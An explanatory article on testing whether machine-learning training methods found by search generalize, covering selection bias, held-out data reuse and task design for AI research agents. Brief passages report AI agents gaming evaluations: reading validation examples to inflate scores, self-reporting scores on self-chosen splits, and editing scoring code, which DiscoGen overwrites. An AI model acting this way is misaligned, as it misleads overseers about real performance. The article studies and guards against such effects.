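# Evidence that a training method works beyond the tasks it was found on

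## What it means for a training method to generalize

In machine learning, a training method is a rule for turning data or experience into a trained model. One example is an optimizer, which converts the error on each batch of data into small changes to the model's weights. Another is a loss function, which defines the number that training tries to reduce. Other examples include the update rules of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions, and the recipes companies use to fine-tune a language model after its initial training.

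Researchers, search programs and AI agents find new training methods by trying candidates on a limited set of tasks and keeping the one that scores best. The published claim is usually that this method should also help on datasets, models and training budgets that nobody tried. The field's standard precaution, the held-out test set, checks whether a trained model generalizes, but not whether the method that trained it does.

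### Two nested loops

To train a model, a program feeds it some examples, computes the loss, adjusts the weights and repeats this loop, often for many thousands of steps, until the model is good at one task. The search for a training method is an outer loop around this one. Someone (or some program) picks a method, runs the entire inner loop with it and uses the finished model's score to decide what to try next. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the inner loop, which runs over the examples of a task, from the outer loop, which runs over a set of tasks.

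Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, wrote the pair as one optimization problem inside another. Lightly simplified, it is:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L^{\text{search}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\ \text{val}_i\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} L^{\text{task}}\big(\theta,\ \omega,\ \text{train}_i\big)$$

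Here $\omega$ is the training method, $\theta_i$ is the model's weights for the $i$-th of $M$ search tasks, and each task has its own training and validation data. The right-hand expression is the inner loop, which finds the weights that minimize the task's loss with $\omega$ fixed. The left-hand expression is the search, which finds the $\omega$ whose trained models do best on the validation data, summed over the tasks. The search can affect the weights only through $\omega$, which the inner loop cannot change. Scoring a single candidate therefore requires $M$ complete training runs, which is why search tasks tend to be small.

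The search does not have to be automatic. A graduate student who tries six loss functions and keeps the best has run both loops. Hospedales and colleagues reserve the word "meta-learning" for searches that optimize an explicit outer objective end to end, though they concede that random search over settings would also fit the general definition. The broader definition is more useful for questions of transfer, because a person can overfit a handful of tasks just as a program can.

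### Why a model's test set does not test the method

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the task generator DiscoGen, gives a simple example. An AI agent develops a loss function for image classifiers, using feedback from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs. The finished loss function is then used to train a classifier on a third collection, CIFAR-100.

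For each candidate loss, the inner loop trains a classifier on the CIFAR-10 training images and scores it on the test images. The test images weren't used to set the classifier's weights, so the score is an unbiased estimate of how well that classifier handles new photographs of the same ten classes. But if the search repeats this for two hundred candidate losses and keeps the best, the test images have influenced the choice of loss.

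Holding out more CIFAR-10 images until the search is over would correct only for a lucky fit to particular images. If the winning loss function works well with ten distinct classes but badly with a hundred similar ones, no number of extra CIFAR-10 images will reveal it. Each dataset is one data point about a method, just as each image is one data point about a model, so the search in the example rests on two data points and the test on one.

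Reinforcement learning researchers met the problem early because their benchmarks are simulators that anyone can run without limit. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, distinguishes data overfitting, where the learned function fits one sample too closely, from environment overfitting, where the learning algorithm fits one environment too closely. In its extreme example, an "algorithm" for the classic toy problem Mountain Car already contains the optimal policy. It will beat every algorithm that has to learn, and fresh data from the same simulator will never reveal the overfitting.

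The confusion persists in benchmarks for AI research agents. Goldie and colleagues point out that several of these, including MLE-Bench and MLGym-Bench, score an agent's work on the test portion of the same datasets the agent used to develop it. They allow that this is sometimes the right measurement, as a recent case shows. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 104 hours to fine-tune one small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score on a hidden suite of questions, which the agents did not know existed, rose from 9.2 to 48.2, against 47.9 for the manufacturer's own fine-tuned version. That is good evidence about the model, but it leaves open whether the same recipe would improve a different base model, which could be tested only by running it again from another starting point. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it would, since they define a recipe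 to include the checkpoint it starts from.

### The gain, and three claims about it

Let a task $t$ be everything that stays the same when one training method replaces another: the dataset and the scoring rule, but also the model's architecture, its size and the length of training. Let A be the new method and B the baseline, the established method that A is supposed to beat. The gain on $t$ is

$$d(t) = \text{score of A on } t \;-\; \text{score of B on } t,$$

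with the order reversed for measures such as loss, where lower is better. Write $P$ for the search distribution, the range of tasks on which the search tried its candidates, and $Q$ for the target distribution, the range on which the method is supposed to work. The mean gains are

$$D_P = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\,[d(t)], \qquad D_Q = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[d(t)].$$

Suppose the new loss beats the usual one by 1.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet, the two search tasks, but loses by 0.5 on CIFAR-100. The average gain on the search tasks, +1.0, is neither $D_P$ nor $D_Q$. The −0.5 is a very rough estimate of $D_P$ if all three datasets count as draws from a single family of photo-classification tasks. If $Q$ includes medical scans or text, none of the three results is much evidence about $D_Q$.

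Three different claims can hide behind the sentence "A is better than B":

1. A beats B on the search tasks themselves.
2. A beats B on new tasks from the search distribution, so that $D_P > 0$.
3. A beats B on the target distribution, so that $D_Q > 0$.

Sometimes a method only needs to work on the task it was found on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a program called autoresearch, which lets an AI agent repeatedly rewrite a small model's training code. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran it overnight on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. If the company only needs the changes to work on that model, the search task is also the target task. Whiteson and colleagues would call this fitting rather than overfitting. In their view, specializing to the target distribution is always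 good, however narrow the target, and the harm comes from specializing to the evaluation at the expense of performance on the target.

The step from the first claim to the second can fail because the method has been fitted to peculiarities of the search tasks. Hospedales and colleagues call this meta-overfitting and describe it as relatively common, especially when the search tasks are few. Adding more tasks from $P$ is the natural remedy, but it helps much less with the step from the second claim to the third, because $Q$ contains things $P$ does not. A search over a thousand small image datasets could estimate $D_P$ almost exactly and still leave $D_Q$ for language models unknown.

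Published terms do not always match these claims. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an "in-distribution" score that comes from the search tasks. That score supports the first claim, not the second, though the term might suggest otherwise.

$D_Q$ is also only a mean, so a method with a positive $D_Q$ can still lose on many tasks. In the DiscoGen experiments, the ranking of agent-written algorithms changed from one dataset to the next even within a single discovery problem. Averaging also requires comparable units, and a point of classification accuracy isn't comparable to a point in a video game. Authors also rarely write down $P$ and $Q$. Whiteson and colleagues wanted evaluators to draw test environments from a stated distribution partly because it specifies how general a method is supposed to be. Without a stated distribution,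 readers tend to assume a generously broad $Q$.

### How the target can differ from the search

The target distribution can depart from the search distribution in at least six ways:

- The dataset changes while the kind of problem stays the same, as with CIFAR-100 above.
- The domain changes, for instance from images to text.
- The task format changes, for instance from labelling fixed examples to reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions determine what data it gets.
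- The model architecture changes, for instance from a plain layered network to a transformer, the design behind current language models.
- The model grows. The experiments in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) go from a one-layer network 32 units wide to models with hundreds of millions of parameters.
- Training runs longer. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) the search used runs of 160 steps and the language-model tests ran for 100,000.

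The last of these is easy to underrate because the problem itself seems unchanged. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve the training program of a small language model, with ten minutes of training per candidate. They then retrained six of the winning programs from scratch for an hour, alongside the unmodified reference program. In 30 minutes, one winner reached a quality that the reference took almost 48 minutes to match. Its lead lasted until about minute 51. After an hour all six were behind the reference, which had an error of 0.9295 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 0.9365 for the best of the six. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. In two of the programs, it had fallen to its minimum before the half-hour mark. So $d(t)$ was positive for a half-hour task and negative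 for an hour-long one, with the same data and model.

The agents had been searching for ways to reach a modest quality with little compute, not for the best model after an hour. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent the collected ideas and let it search again with one-hour runs, its program reached 0.9112 and beat the reference. The ideas were therefore useful for one-hour runs, but only after another search at that length.

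*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect among hand-designed optimizers. Their loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate decayed, so the optimizer with the lowest loss halfway through training could end up behind another.

Some methods cross many of these gaps at once. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) found an optimizer on four tasks with 8×8-pixel images and runs of at most 2,000 steps. They then used it on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on a 50,000-step image task and on Atari games, where it matched or beat a tuned standard optimizer. This success is strong evidence because so much changed, though a failure would have been harder to interpret, since any of the changes could have caused it. Moudgil and colleagues left the learning rate out of the learned rule and,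 in most of the tests, tried seven values of it on the new task, so the method that transferred was an update rule plus a small search for its step size.

### How methods are found

Hand design is the oldest way to search for a training method. A person has an idea, often with some theory behind it, tries variants and publishes the one that works, with no obligation to count how many they tried.

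A second approach replaces a hand-written formula with a small neural network. In a learned optimizer, this network takes in gradients and their running averages and outputs a change to the weights of the model being trained. The search adjusts the small network's weights, commonly by evolution strategies, which make many copies of the network with random noise added, train a model with each copy, and shift the network's weights towards the copies that did well.

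Symbolic search represents the method as a readable formula or program. It stores each candidate as a tree of operations, changes nodes at random, swaps branches between candidates and keeps the best ones. This takes many tries. Goldie and colleagues note that the search behind Lion, an optimizer from 2023, evaluated 30,000 functions for a single seed (one setting of the random choices), even though it started from hand-written optimizers.

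In the newest searches, AI agents read the earlier scores and write the next candidate as code. In 2025, Goldie and colleagues said such searches usually try tens of candidates. The number has grown since then, and Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days.

The kind of search may affect what transfers. Goldie and colleagues compared several kinds on the same problem, finding a replacement for the part of a standard reinforcement-learning loss that penalizes large policy changes. The losses proposed by a language model scored worst on the search tasks and best on new environments, probably because they stayed close to the hand-written loss from which the search started, which already worked widely. The evidence is thin, because each approach was searched only once and the language model's proposals used settings tuned separately for each environment. On another problem, designing an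 optimizer with many unusual inputs, the language model's proposals did badly everywhere. Still, the first result shows that a ranking by gain on the search tasks can reverse on the target.

### Found on small models, used on large ones

A search requires a training run for each candidate, so almost nobody can afford to run it on the model they care about. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model and kept 20 changes, which together sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. He expects every leading laboratory to have agents tune small models and then, in his words quoted by Kahn, "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Each promotion assumes that the third claim holds at a size where testing it is expensive.

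Tests of optimizers show how uncertain it is that a gain on small models will carry over to larger ones. Wen and colleagues tested ten rivals of AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found almost no such decline. Three optimizers of the same family stayed near 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) were adjusted for model size by the right rules. Under the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

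Part of the disagreement may come from how the settings for the largest model were chosen. Wen and colleagues tuned directly on models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings for larger ones. A speedup of 1.4 times reaches the same loss with about 29% less training, while a speedup of 1.1 times saves only about 9%. A laboratory that had compared the optimizers only at 0.1 billion parameters could not tell which saving to expect.

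## How searching inflates the winner's score

A gain can carry over to larger models or new data only if it exists on the search tasks, and the winning score is a poor guide to whether it does. The same method can score differently with another random seed or another sample of test examples, so a search that keeps the highest score favours lucky methods as well as good ones. Selection bias is the amount by which the winner's score overstates the method's true quality as a result.

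### The best of many equal methods

Suppose a search tries $K$ candidates that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and measures the gain of each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. Every true gain is zero, so the measured gains are $K$ draws of pure noise. The chance that one draw stays below $z$ standard deviations is $\Phi(z)$, the normal distribution function, and the chance that all $K$ do is $\Phi(z)^K$. Setting $\Phi(z)^{K} = 1/2$ gives the typical winner. For $K = 150$ this requires $\Phi(z) = 0.9954$, or $z = 2.6$. The average winner is a little higher, because an occasional very lucky draw pulls the mean up. If $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws, then

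$$\mathbb{E}[\text{winner's measured gain}] = \kappa_K\, s.$$

| Candidates $K$ | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 150 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa_K$ | 0 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 2.65 | 3.24 |

With $s = 2$ points of accuracy, the best of 150 candidates will appear to beat the baseline by 5.3 points on average, even if none of them is actually better. The inflation grows slowly with $K$, and the first ten candidates already produce more than half of it. A graduate student who tests ten ideas is therefore not much safer than a program that tests 150. Because the growth is slow, a rough count of the candidates is enough to estimate the bias.

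In practice the errors are partly correlated. A baseline that scores badly by chance makes every candidate look better by the same amount, which inflates the reported gain but doesn't affect the choice between candidates. Variants of one idea also tend to have errors in the same direction, so 150 of them behave like fewer independent draws.

### How much of the gain is real

Real candidates differ in quality. Let their true gains vary around zero with standard deviation $\tau = 1$ point, and keep $s = 2$. The measured gains now have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = 2.24$, so the best of 150 shows about $2.65 \times 2.24 = 5.9$ points. Only part of the variance among the measured gains comes from real differences:

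$$h = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} = \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2.$$

On average, the same fraction $h$, called the shrinkage factor, of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. That leaves about 1.2 points, and the other 4.7 disappear when someone measures the winner again. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same model to AI systems that edit themselves, and traces it to the equation breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will reappear in the offspring. To estimate $h$, a searcher can rerun a few candidates with fresh seeds to find $s^2$, then subtract it from the variance of all the candidates' recorded scores to get $\tau^2$.

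Measuring each candidate more precisely lowers the winner's measured score and leads to a better choice of method. If seeds are the only source of noise, giving each candidate four times as many reduces $s$ to 1, and the winner shows a gain of 3.7 points, of which 1.9 are real. Even without extra compute, searching 37 candidates with four runs each finds a winner with a real gain of about 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.2 for 150 candidates with one run each.

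The winner's true score is closer than its measured score to that of the average candidate, which may well be worse than the baseline. If the average candidate scores 2 points below the baseline, the best of 150 will appear to gain 3.9 points but actually be 0.8 points worse than the baseline.

Hu and Tang found conditions close to this when small language models repeatedly rewrote their own task instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites improved on the instruction they started from. In a pre-registered experiment, loops kept any rewrite that scored higher on the same 16 questions. Their final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 held-out questions. When the loops used 256 questions to select rewrites, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy did not improve.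 The same arithmetic applies to anything a search selects by score, including training methods.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, measured this effect for a training method that adds an extra reward to help a reinforcement-learning agent explore grid-world puzzles. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 rewards on two tasks, with three seeds per task. Metoyer then retested the top three rewards from each search by training with ten new seeds. The scores of all three evolved rewards fell, with the best dropping from 0.707 to 0.587 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of all three rewards from the random search rose, and each ended above every evolved one. Selection bias predicts the falls but not the rises. The scores may have risen because candidates in the same batch shared seeds, so unlucky seeds could have lowered a good reward's original score.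 Three seeds per task were too few to tell which search had found the better reward.

Fresh seeds on the same two tasks correct only for luck in the training runs. When the claim is about $D_P$, the mean gain over the whole search distribution, $s$ also includes luck in which tasks the search used, and only new tasks can remove that luck.

### When the held-out set joins the search

The usual defence is to score the winner on data that the search never used. This works only once, because if the winner scores poorly and the researcher goes back for another candidate, the held-out data have begun to influence the search.

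Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate the problem of reusing held-out data from two simpler ones. Picking the best of several candidates inflates its score, and testing over many rounds gives more chances for an error. Both would happen even with fresh data in every round, and standard statistical corrections deal with them by counting the tests. Counting the tests doesn't correct for reuse, because the searcher uses earlier scores to build later candidates, which makes those candidates depend on the held-out data.

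Combining the results of many attempts can inflate a score far more than picking the best one, as an artificial example shows. Suppose 1,000 answer sheets are filled in at random for a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The best sheet will score about 51.6%, which is 3.24 standard deviations above chance, with each standard deviation equal to half a percentage point. Now suppose someone reverses every sheet that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote of the 1,000 sheets. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test but only 50% on new questions. Each score gives a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines that information. A researcher who keeps every small change that raised the validation score, and combines them all in one recipe, is doing a much milder version of the same thing.

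### Keeping some of the data clean

The simplest remedy is to split the tasks into three sets. Search tasks guide the search, selection tasks are used only to choose among the finalists, and test tasks influence neither step. Choosing among five finalists inflates the winner's selection score by about $1.16s$ at most, much less than the $2.65s$ for 150 candidates, but the score is still too inflated to report as the result. The reported score comes from the test tasks, which can serve this purpose only if nobody changes the method after seeing it.

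*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent for machine-learning competitions that uses such a split. The agent uses 80% of the labelled examples for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. The competition's own test set then scores that submission. This split divides the examples of a single task. Testing a training method requires dividing whole tasks instead, which leaves few in each group when there are only a dozen. Even when only examples are divided, a separate selection set can lead to worse models. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites a 2018 study by Lévesque in which this happened because the search had less data.

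Other remedies let people reuse a held-out set by limiting what each query reveals. The reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, answers an analyst's queries through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each query's result on the training set with its result on the holdout. If the two agree to within a threshold, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out, so an analyst can ask a great many questions only if few of them overfit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size.

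*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar safeguard for competition leaderboards. Entrants see a new score, which is rounded, only when a submission clearly beats their previous best. Otherwise they learn only that it did not. This would prevent the majority-vote trick above, which requires exact scores for a thousand useless submissions. Blum and Hardt proved that the method stays accurate however entrants adapt, and it also worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

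These guarantees weaken as the number of held-out items shrinks, which limits their use for training methods. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) works out the bound for a version of the Ladder that reports only "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 validation examples, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, every reported accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true value with 95% confidence. If the held-out items are 20 tasks, the same formula gives a margin of 74 points. The formula assumes the worst case, so the real error would usually be far smaller, but a 74-point margin is too wide to be useful. With only a handful of held-out tasks, the only dependable rule is to evaluate on them once.

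### What years of reuse did to benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers have long tuned models on the same test sets, and this has inflated scores less than the theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures for collecting and labelling images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Later models lost the least, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they followed many more rounds of tuning on the old images. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder.

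In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and others compared the public and final leaderboards of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants can check their scores repeatedly on the public leaderboard, but according to Bertran and colleagues, the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One explanation is that models built for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so a thousand submissions are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

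In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings by validation score with deliberately choosing them by test score. Each search tried 30 random settings. Choosing by test score raised reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small paraphrase-detection dataset. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 searches, both methods picked the same setting. The ranking of the architectures barely changed.

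Fregonara and colleagues take this as a reason to be more relaxed about the practice, and they may be right for leaderboards. But the rankings held up because every architecture got the same 30 tries, so all the scores rose by similar amounts. In a search for a new training method, the winner is often the best of many candidates, while the baseline is a single established recipe. Only the new method's score is then inflated, and the measured gain includes all of that inflation.

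Inflated scores do no harm to the choice of setting if the best one still scores highest, so Schneider and colleagues looked for harm to the choice itself. They define overtuning as the test error of the setting that currently leads on validation data, minus the lowest test error of any setting that led earlier. Suppose tuning starts at a test error of 20%, reaches a setting with 15%, and ends on one with 16% because that setting's validation score was slightly better. Overtuning is then 1 point. Dividing it by the possible 5-point improvement gives a relative overtuning of 0.2. A relative value above 1 means that tuning left the model worse than it was at the start.

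They computed this for tuning runs from seven earlier studies, excluding runs that tuning had hardly improved. About 60% showed no overtuning, but in about 10% the relative value exceeded 1. Overtuning was worse with little data and with a single validation split, and repeated cross-validation (averaging over many splits) reduced it. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off.

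The shrinkage factor roughly predicts the difference between these findings and the ImageNet result. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so $s$ is a fraction of a point. The models differed by tens of points, so nearly all of a leader's advantage was real. In the data that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, the training sets had between 500 and 5,000 examples, and the settings often performed almost equally well, which makes $h$ small. A search that scores training methods on three or four tasks is probably closer to the second case.

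### Searches run by AI agents

Human researchers reused ImageNet slowly and with some idea of why a change should work. An AI agent can submit hundreds of candidates in a few days, but tests from 2026 show that this doesn't by itself cause much overfitting. Bertran and colleagues let Claude agents work on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. Validation and held-out scores moved together on all eight. Agents that learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far did as well as agents that saw exact scores, so their progress evidently didn't depend on that extra detail. The result did depend on preventing agents from reading the validation examples. When agents could read them and were told to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored more than 10% better on validation than on held-out data.

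Sun and colleagues ran a longer search, in which a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and tested them all on the same 2,000 examples. When they simply accepted the best-scoring change, nearly 20% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. These false improvements were small, however, and a few large real ones made up most of the total gain. The final classifier had improved by 7.0 points, and its score overstated this by only 0.4 points, or 0.15 with 10,000 examples. A stricter rule, which returned only accept-or-reject decisions and demanded stronger evidence as the search went on, accepted no false changes and reached the same final accuracy. The simple rule was therefore good enough for building a classifier, but its list of accepted changes would be unreliable if published as discoveries.

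Hambardzumyan and colleagues examined earlier reports that research agents get worse when they search for longer. They reproduced the decline by letting agents choose their own validation splits and report their own scores. When an outside program scored every candidate on one fixed, hidden set, the decline disappeared, and after 72 hours the agents ranked 18.4 percentile points higher against human competitors. Choosing the final submission on unseen data instead of the search set made little further difference. They therefore attribute the earlier decline to evaluation noise, not overfitting. In the terms used here, however, picking a candidate because its own split was lucky is selection bias with a large $s$. A fixed set helps because the luck of the split then affects all candidates about equally.

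All three experiments measured whether a model's score held up on new examples of the same task, and most of the validation sets had thousands of examples. A search for a training method has far fewer independent measurements because each task counts only once, so the winner's score could be inflated much more than in these experiments.

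## How to choose the held-out tasks

Each task counts only once, so a test of a training method depends heavily on which tasks the researcher holds out. A held-out task's score must not have influenced the search, and the task must differ from the search tasks in some way the researcher can name. The searcher also must not have learned about the task by another route, such as data shared with a search task or text in a language model's pretraining data.

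Researchers often don't say how the held-out tasks differ from the search tasks, although that difference determines what a good score means. Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) stated it for each experiment in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*. They had AI agents write kernels, which are formulas that set how strongly an observation at one point influences a statistical model's prediction at another. For blood-sugar forecasts, the agents searched for kernels using data from ten simulated children with diabetes. The researchers then used ten adolescents to choose among the finalists and ten adults to test the winner. For atmospheric gases, the agents searched using records of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. Two of the three test gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, rise and then decline, which none of the search gases does. A kernel that fails only on those two may be unable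 to follow a trend that reverses.

### New datasets, old shortcuts

A test set can be new to the model and still resemble the training data too closely. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares two ways of testing classifiers that flag malicious prompts. In the usual test, the examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and one classifier scored 0.997. This score is the chance that the classifier rates a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When the test examples came from datasets left out of training, the score fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

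Even leaving out whole datasets may not be enough. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on a single dataset, SQuAD, to answer questions by picking a passage from a text. Earlier work had found that such models use shortcuts, such as choosing a passage because it is close to words from the question. Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance on a shortcut by how much less accurate a model was on SQuAD validation questions that the shortcut can't solve than on those it can. They then ranked the models by their reliance on five shortcuts and compared this ranking with the rankings from five datasets commonly used as out-of-distribution tests.

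Two of the five out-of-distribution datasets were nearly useless for finding the robust models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, NaturalQuestions scored 0.09 and SearchQA 0.25, while SQuAD's own in-distribution validation set scored 0.70. A user who picked the top model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could get one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the best choice.

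Part of the explanation is that the test datasets share shortcuts with SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on each test dataset and found that most relied on SQuAD's shortcuts at least as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best of the five datasets at exposing them. Nobody could have predicted from a dataset's name or origin how good a test it would be.

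A training method can also do well through a shortcut. Some winners in *Auto-Research Arena* were ahead at half an hour because they lowered the learning rate early, and a half-hour test on different text could easily have missed this. A sensible precaution is to run a method known to be overfitted through the proposed held-out tasks. If it passes, those tasks can't detect that kind of overfitting.

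### How DiscoGen hides the test

DiscoGen, the task generator built by Goldie and colleagues, keeps search and test separate by creating the code for the test environments last. In one example, an AI agent has to write a loss function and a network for reinforcement learning. It can experiment on Ant, a simulated walking robot, and on Freeway, a simplified Atari game. DiscoGen creates the code for the two test environments, Pusher and Craftax, only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't look them up in its files. At that point, DiscoGen also overwrites every file except the agent's loss and network, which removes any changes the agent made to the scoring code.

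The generator can produce a very large number of tasks by recombining a few ingredients. Suppose a domain has $m$ replaceable modules (such as the loss or the optimizer), $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the underlying code. The number of tasks is

$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1).$$

The 2 counts the possible starting points, an empty file or a working baseline. The 3 counts the possible objectives: a better score, less energy or less time. Each module is either open to the agent or fixed, and at least one must be open, which gives $2^m - 1$ choices. Each dataset serves for search, for testing or not at all, which gives $3^d$ assignments. Of these, $2^d$ have no search dataset and $2^d$ have no test dataset, so both groups have to go. The final 1 puts back the assignment that uses no dataset, which the formula has subtracted twice. Image classification has four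 modules, nine datasets and one version of the code, so

$$N = 6 \times 15 \times (19{,}683 - 1{,}024 + 1) = 1{,}679{,}400.$$

The 14 domains give about 99 billion recombinations in total, 98% of them from multi-agent reinforcement learning, but they list only 97 datasets and environments. The recombinations are useful for training a research agent, which needs many practice problems, but much less useful for testing whether a particular loss function transfers, because regrouping the same nine image datasets adds no new images.

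The 97 are not fully independent, either. In DiscoBench, the fixed set of DiscoGen tasks that Goldie and colleagues use to compare agents, CIFAR-10 is a search dataset for image classification. Two of the five test datasets are altered versions of it, CIFAR-10-C with corrupted images and CIFAR-10-LT with some classes much rarer than others. They can show whether a method tolerates corruption or imbalance, but they are weak evidence that it works on new kinds of photographs. For detecting speech from brain recordings, all seven datasets come from one person listening to different chapters of Sherlock Holmes, so a method could do well on the test datasets and still fail on another person's recordings.

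Leakage through pretraining is harder to prevent. DiscoGen hides which datasets it will use for testing, but many of them are famous. A language model trained on hundreds of papers about CIFAR-100 may write a loss that suits CIFAR-100 even if it isn't told that the test includes it. Goldie and colleagues ran their evaluation before they published DiscoBench, so the agents could not have been trained on its tasks, and they plan a private version with undisclosed datasets. Human researchers also use prior knowledge of this kind in a search, and the baseline reflects it too, since people developed and refined the standard methods on many of these benchmarks over years.

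### Whether the agents overfitted

For each domain, DiscoBench has one task per module and one in which all modules are open. Goldie and colleagues gave three open-weight language models the same agent software and let each search three times per task. The baseline was the standard implementation of the modules. They summarized the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player gains points by beating others, and a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of about 91%. The table gives the ratings with 95% intervals. The last column uses the rating differences to calculate how often the baseline is expected to beat each agent.

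| | Search tasks | Test tasks | Baseline's expected win rate, search → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1129 (1109–1150) | 1144 (1120–1166) | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 (1013–1049) | 998 (974–1016) | 64% → 70% |
| Devstral2 | 948 (928–969) | 928 (909–951) | 74% → 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 (871–914) | 931 (911–955) | 80% → 77% |

Goldie and colleagues note that the baseline does relatively better on the test tasks, and take this as a sign that the agents overfitted to the search tasks. The ratings support that only weakly. If the errors in the two columns are independent, the baseline rose by 15 points with a margin of error of 31, which is compatible with no change. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by 33 with a margin of 28, so its decline is probably real. But GPT-OSS rose by 39, which is the largest change in the table and also beyond its margin. Elo ratings are relative, and the four always average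 about 1000, so when two competitors fall, the others must rise even if their own algorithms work no better than before.

A second analysis gives better evidence. The agents often failed to produce working code, so Goldie and colleagues repeated the single-module tasks until every agent had three working algorithms, leaving out a few tasks that were too hard. The baseline's rating then rose from 1080 on search tasks to 1153 on test tasks, and the intervals (1050–1112 and 1122–1187) don't overlap. Its lead over all three agents grew. The lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 31 points, almost an even match, to 155, an expected win rate of 71%. GPT-OSS's rating rose by 9 points, less than in the first analysis.

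The agents' algorithms did worse on new datasets, but it is less certain that overfitting was the cause. Goldie and colleagues reserved slow datasets for testing to save compute, so the test tasks are not a random sample from the search distribution. An algorithm could do worse on them because it had fitted quirks of the search datasets or because it copes badly with larger problems, and these failures would undermine different claims. Splitting the datasets at random would have separated the two explanations, but it would have used more compute.

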